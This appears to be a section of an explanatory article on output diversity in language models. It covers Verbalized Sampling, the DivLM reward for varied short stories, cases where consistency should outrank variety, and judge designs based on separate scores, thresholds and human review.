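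Asking for probabilities may not be what makes Verbalized Sampling's outputs more diverse. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or worse. On one set of simple questions with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers after a plain request and 87% when also asked for probabilities. Llama 8B covered 92% after the plain request and 94% with probabilities. These questions have short answers, so the result may not apply to poems, but a developer should try the plain request first.

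Both methods help only people who see several responses. If an app shows a user only the first of the five jokes, it may well be the same river of coffee joke that everyone else sees.

### Training for varied stories

Developers can also make variety part of the reward. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys several such methods, including DivPO, which keeps high-quality but rare responses in the training data. Rewarding variety risks rewarding nonsense, because nonsensical responses also vary widely.

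*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) presents DivLM, a method that rewards variety only in stories that are good enough. A model writes several stories for the same prompt, and each story gets a quality score based on whether it follows the prompt, is complete and avoids comments about itself. Badly broken text gets −1. Stories that score at or above a set threshold also receive up to one point for variety, which is the average of four scores for genre, style, tone and names.

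Suppose the threshold is 0.67. A story that passes two of the three quality checks and scores 0.6 for variety gets 1.27. One that passes all three but scores only 0.1 for variety, because it closely resembles the others, gets 1.10. An incoherent story gets −1 however unusual it is. On two small open models, DivLM increased measured diversity by more than 9% on average over other methods while preserving overall quality.

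The scoring rewards one particular kind of variety. An LLM judge assigns each story's genre, style and tone, and the reward is highest when a set of stories is spread evenly over these categories. Readers who ask for a story about a haunted lighthouse may not want as many romances as ghost stories. The method also can't reward differences that have no category, such as telling a story backwards.

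### When variety should give way

Nobody benefits if a chatbot usually says that 17 × 24 is 408 but sometimes says 418. A judge of arithmetic should therefore be as consistent as possible, and the developer can safely train the chatbot towards one answer. Variety is useful in explanations, however, because a pupil who doesn't follow one may understand another.

Varying the answer to a question about drug doses can injure someone. If two medical guidelines set different maximum doses, a model should give every patient the more cautious figure, or explain why the guidelines differ and whom to ask, rather than give 60% of patients one figure and 40% the other. Any disagreement should appear within the answer, so that the patient or a pharmacist can see it.

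A recipe involves both safety and taste. A judge should reject any recipe that leaves chicken undercooked, but how much chilli to add is up to the cook. If the judge combines safety and taste in one score and a model is trained on that score, a small majority preference for mild food could make nearly all of the model's curry recipes mild. Checking safety and taste separately avoids this, as does asking users how hot they like their food.

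The case for variety as a goal is strongest in fiction. One reader may be happy with a well-written story about a lighthouse keeper called Elias, but if a thousand readers each get a story like it, they lose variety, and none of them can tell from their own story. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites Doshi and Hauser (2024), who found that AI help raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. A judge that scores one story at a time can detect the improvement but not the similarity. Still, a competent story should usually beat an incoherent one, so a quality threshold suits fiction well.

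Moral advice is harder. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to move a frail parent into a care home. If the chatbot gives everyone the majority's opinion, it puts the same pressure on millions of families. If it picks an opinion at random, two people in the same situation can get opposite advice for no reason. It would do better to vary its advice with the circumstances and values people describe, and to always include the main considerations on both sides. It should give everyone the same facts about costs and care, and refuse to help anyone neglect the parent.

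In all five cases, variation is worth keeping when it gives people something useful, such as a choice of stories or an answer that fits their tastes. Consistency should take priority when a wrong answer is dangerous or when chance alone decides who gets which answer.

### Separate scores, thresholds and human review

The simplest design is to score the prompts people agree on separately from the prompts that divide them. Suppose two chatbots answer 100 prompts, and people agree about what makes a good answer to 70 of them but not to the other 30. A judge approves 63 of the first chatbot's answers to the agreed prompts and 24 of its answers to the divided ones, compared with 66 and 15 for the second. The first chatbot wins on the total, 87 to 81. The separate scores show that the second does better where people agree, and that the first leads overall only because of the judge's taste on the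 divided prompts. A company can then decide whether it shares that taste.

This approach needs several human ratings for each prompt, because models are poor at detecting which prompts people disagree on. It also doesn't specify what a good answer to such a prompt would be. It is therefore better suited to benchmarks, which use the same prompts many times, than to training.

A second design sets a threshold of acceptability and then measures variety among the answers that pass. The judge only has to reject bad poems, not rank two good ones. Schaeffer and colleagues used one such measure of variety, the effective number of ideas. If a model gives three acceptable kinds of answer 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, the effective number is 1.9. If it gives each a third of the time, the number is 3.

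The results then depend on where the threshold is and who sets it. If an answer passes only when 70% of people find it acceptable, a religious reply to a grieving user could fail even though 40% of people would welcome it. A lower threshold, or a separate one for each group, would let it pass, but might also admit answers that most people find offensive. Developers could set a strict threshold for facts and safety and a lenient one for style, using response sets to ask people what they would accept instead of what they like best. A threshold also ignores how good a passing answer is, so a competent story and a brilliant one count the same. That would be a poor way to judge a literary prize, but it may be acceptable in training if it preserves more than one kind of story.

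The third design sends divided items to people. It makes most sense where mistakes are serious and cases are few, as with a hospital's policy on how a chatbot should discuss end-of-life care. It can't cover ordinary training. If 24% to 39% of a million comparisons are divided, as in the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, getting five ratings for each would take 1.2 to 1.95 million judgments.

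Human review also achieves little if one reviewer decides each case, because that replaces the judge's taste with the reviewer's. Several reviewers with different views should rate each case, and the developer should store all their ratings and reasons. If they split 60 to 40 again, the developer can offer users both answers or say openly which one it has chosen.
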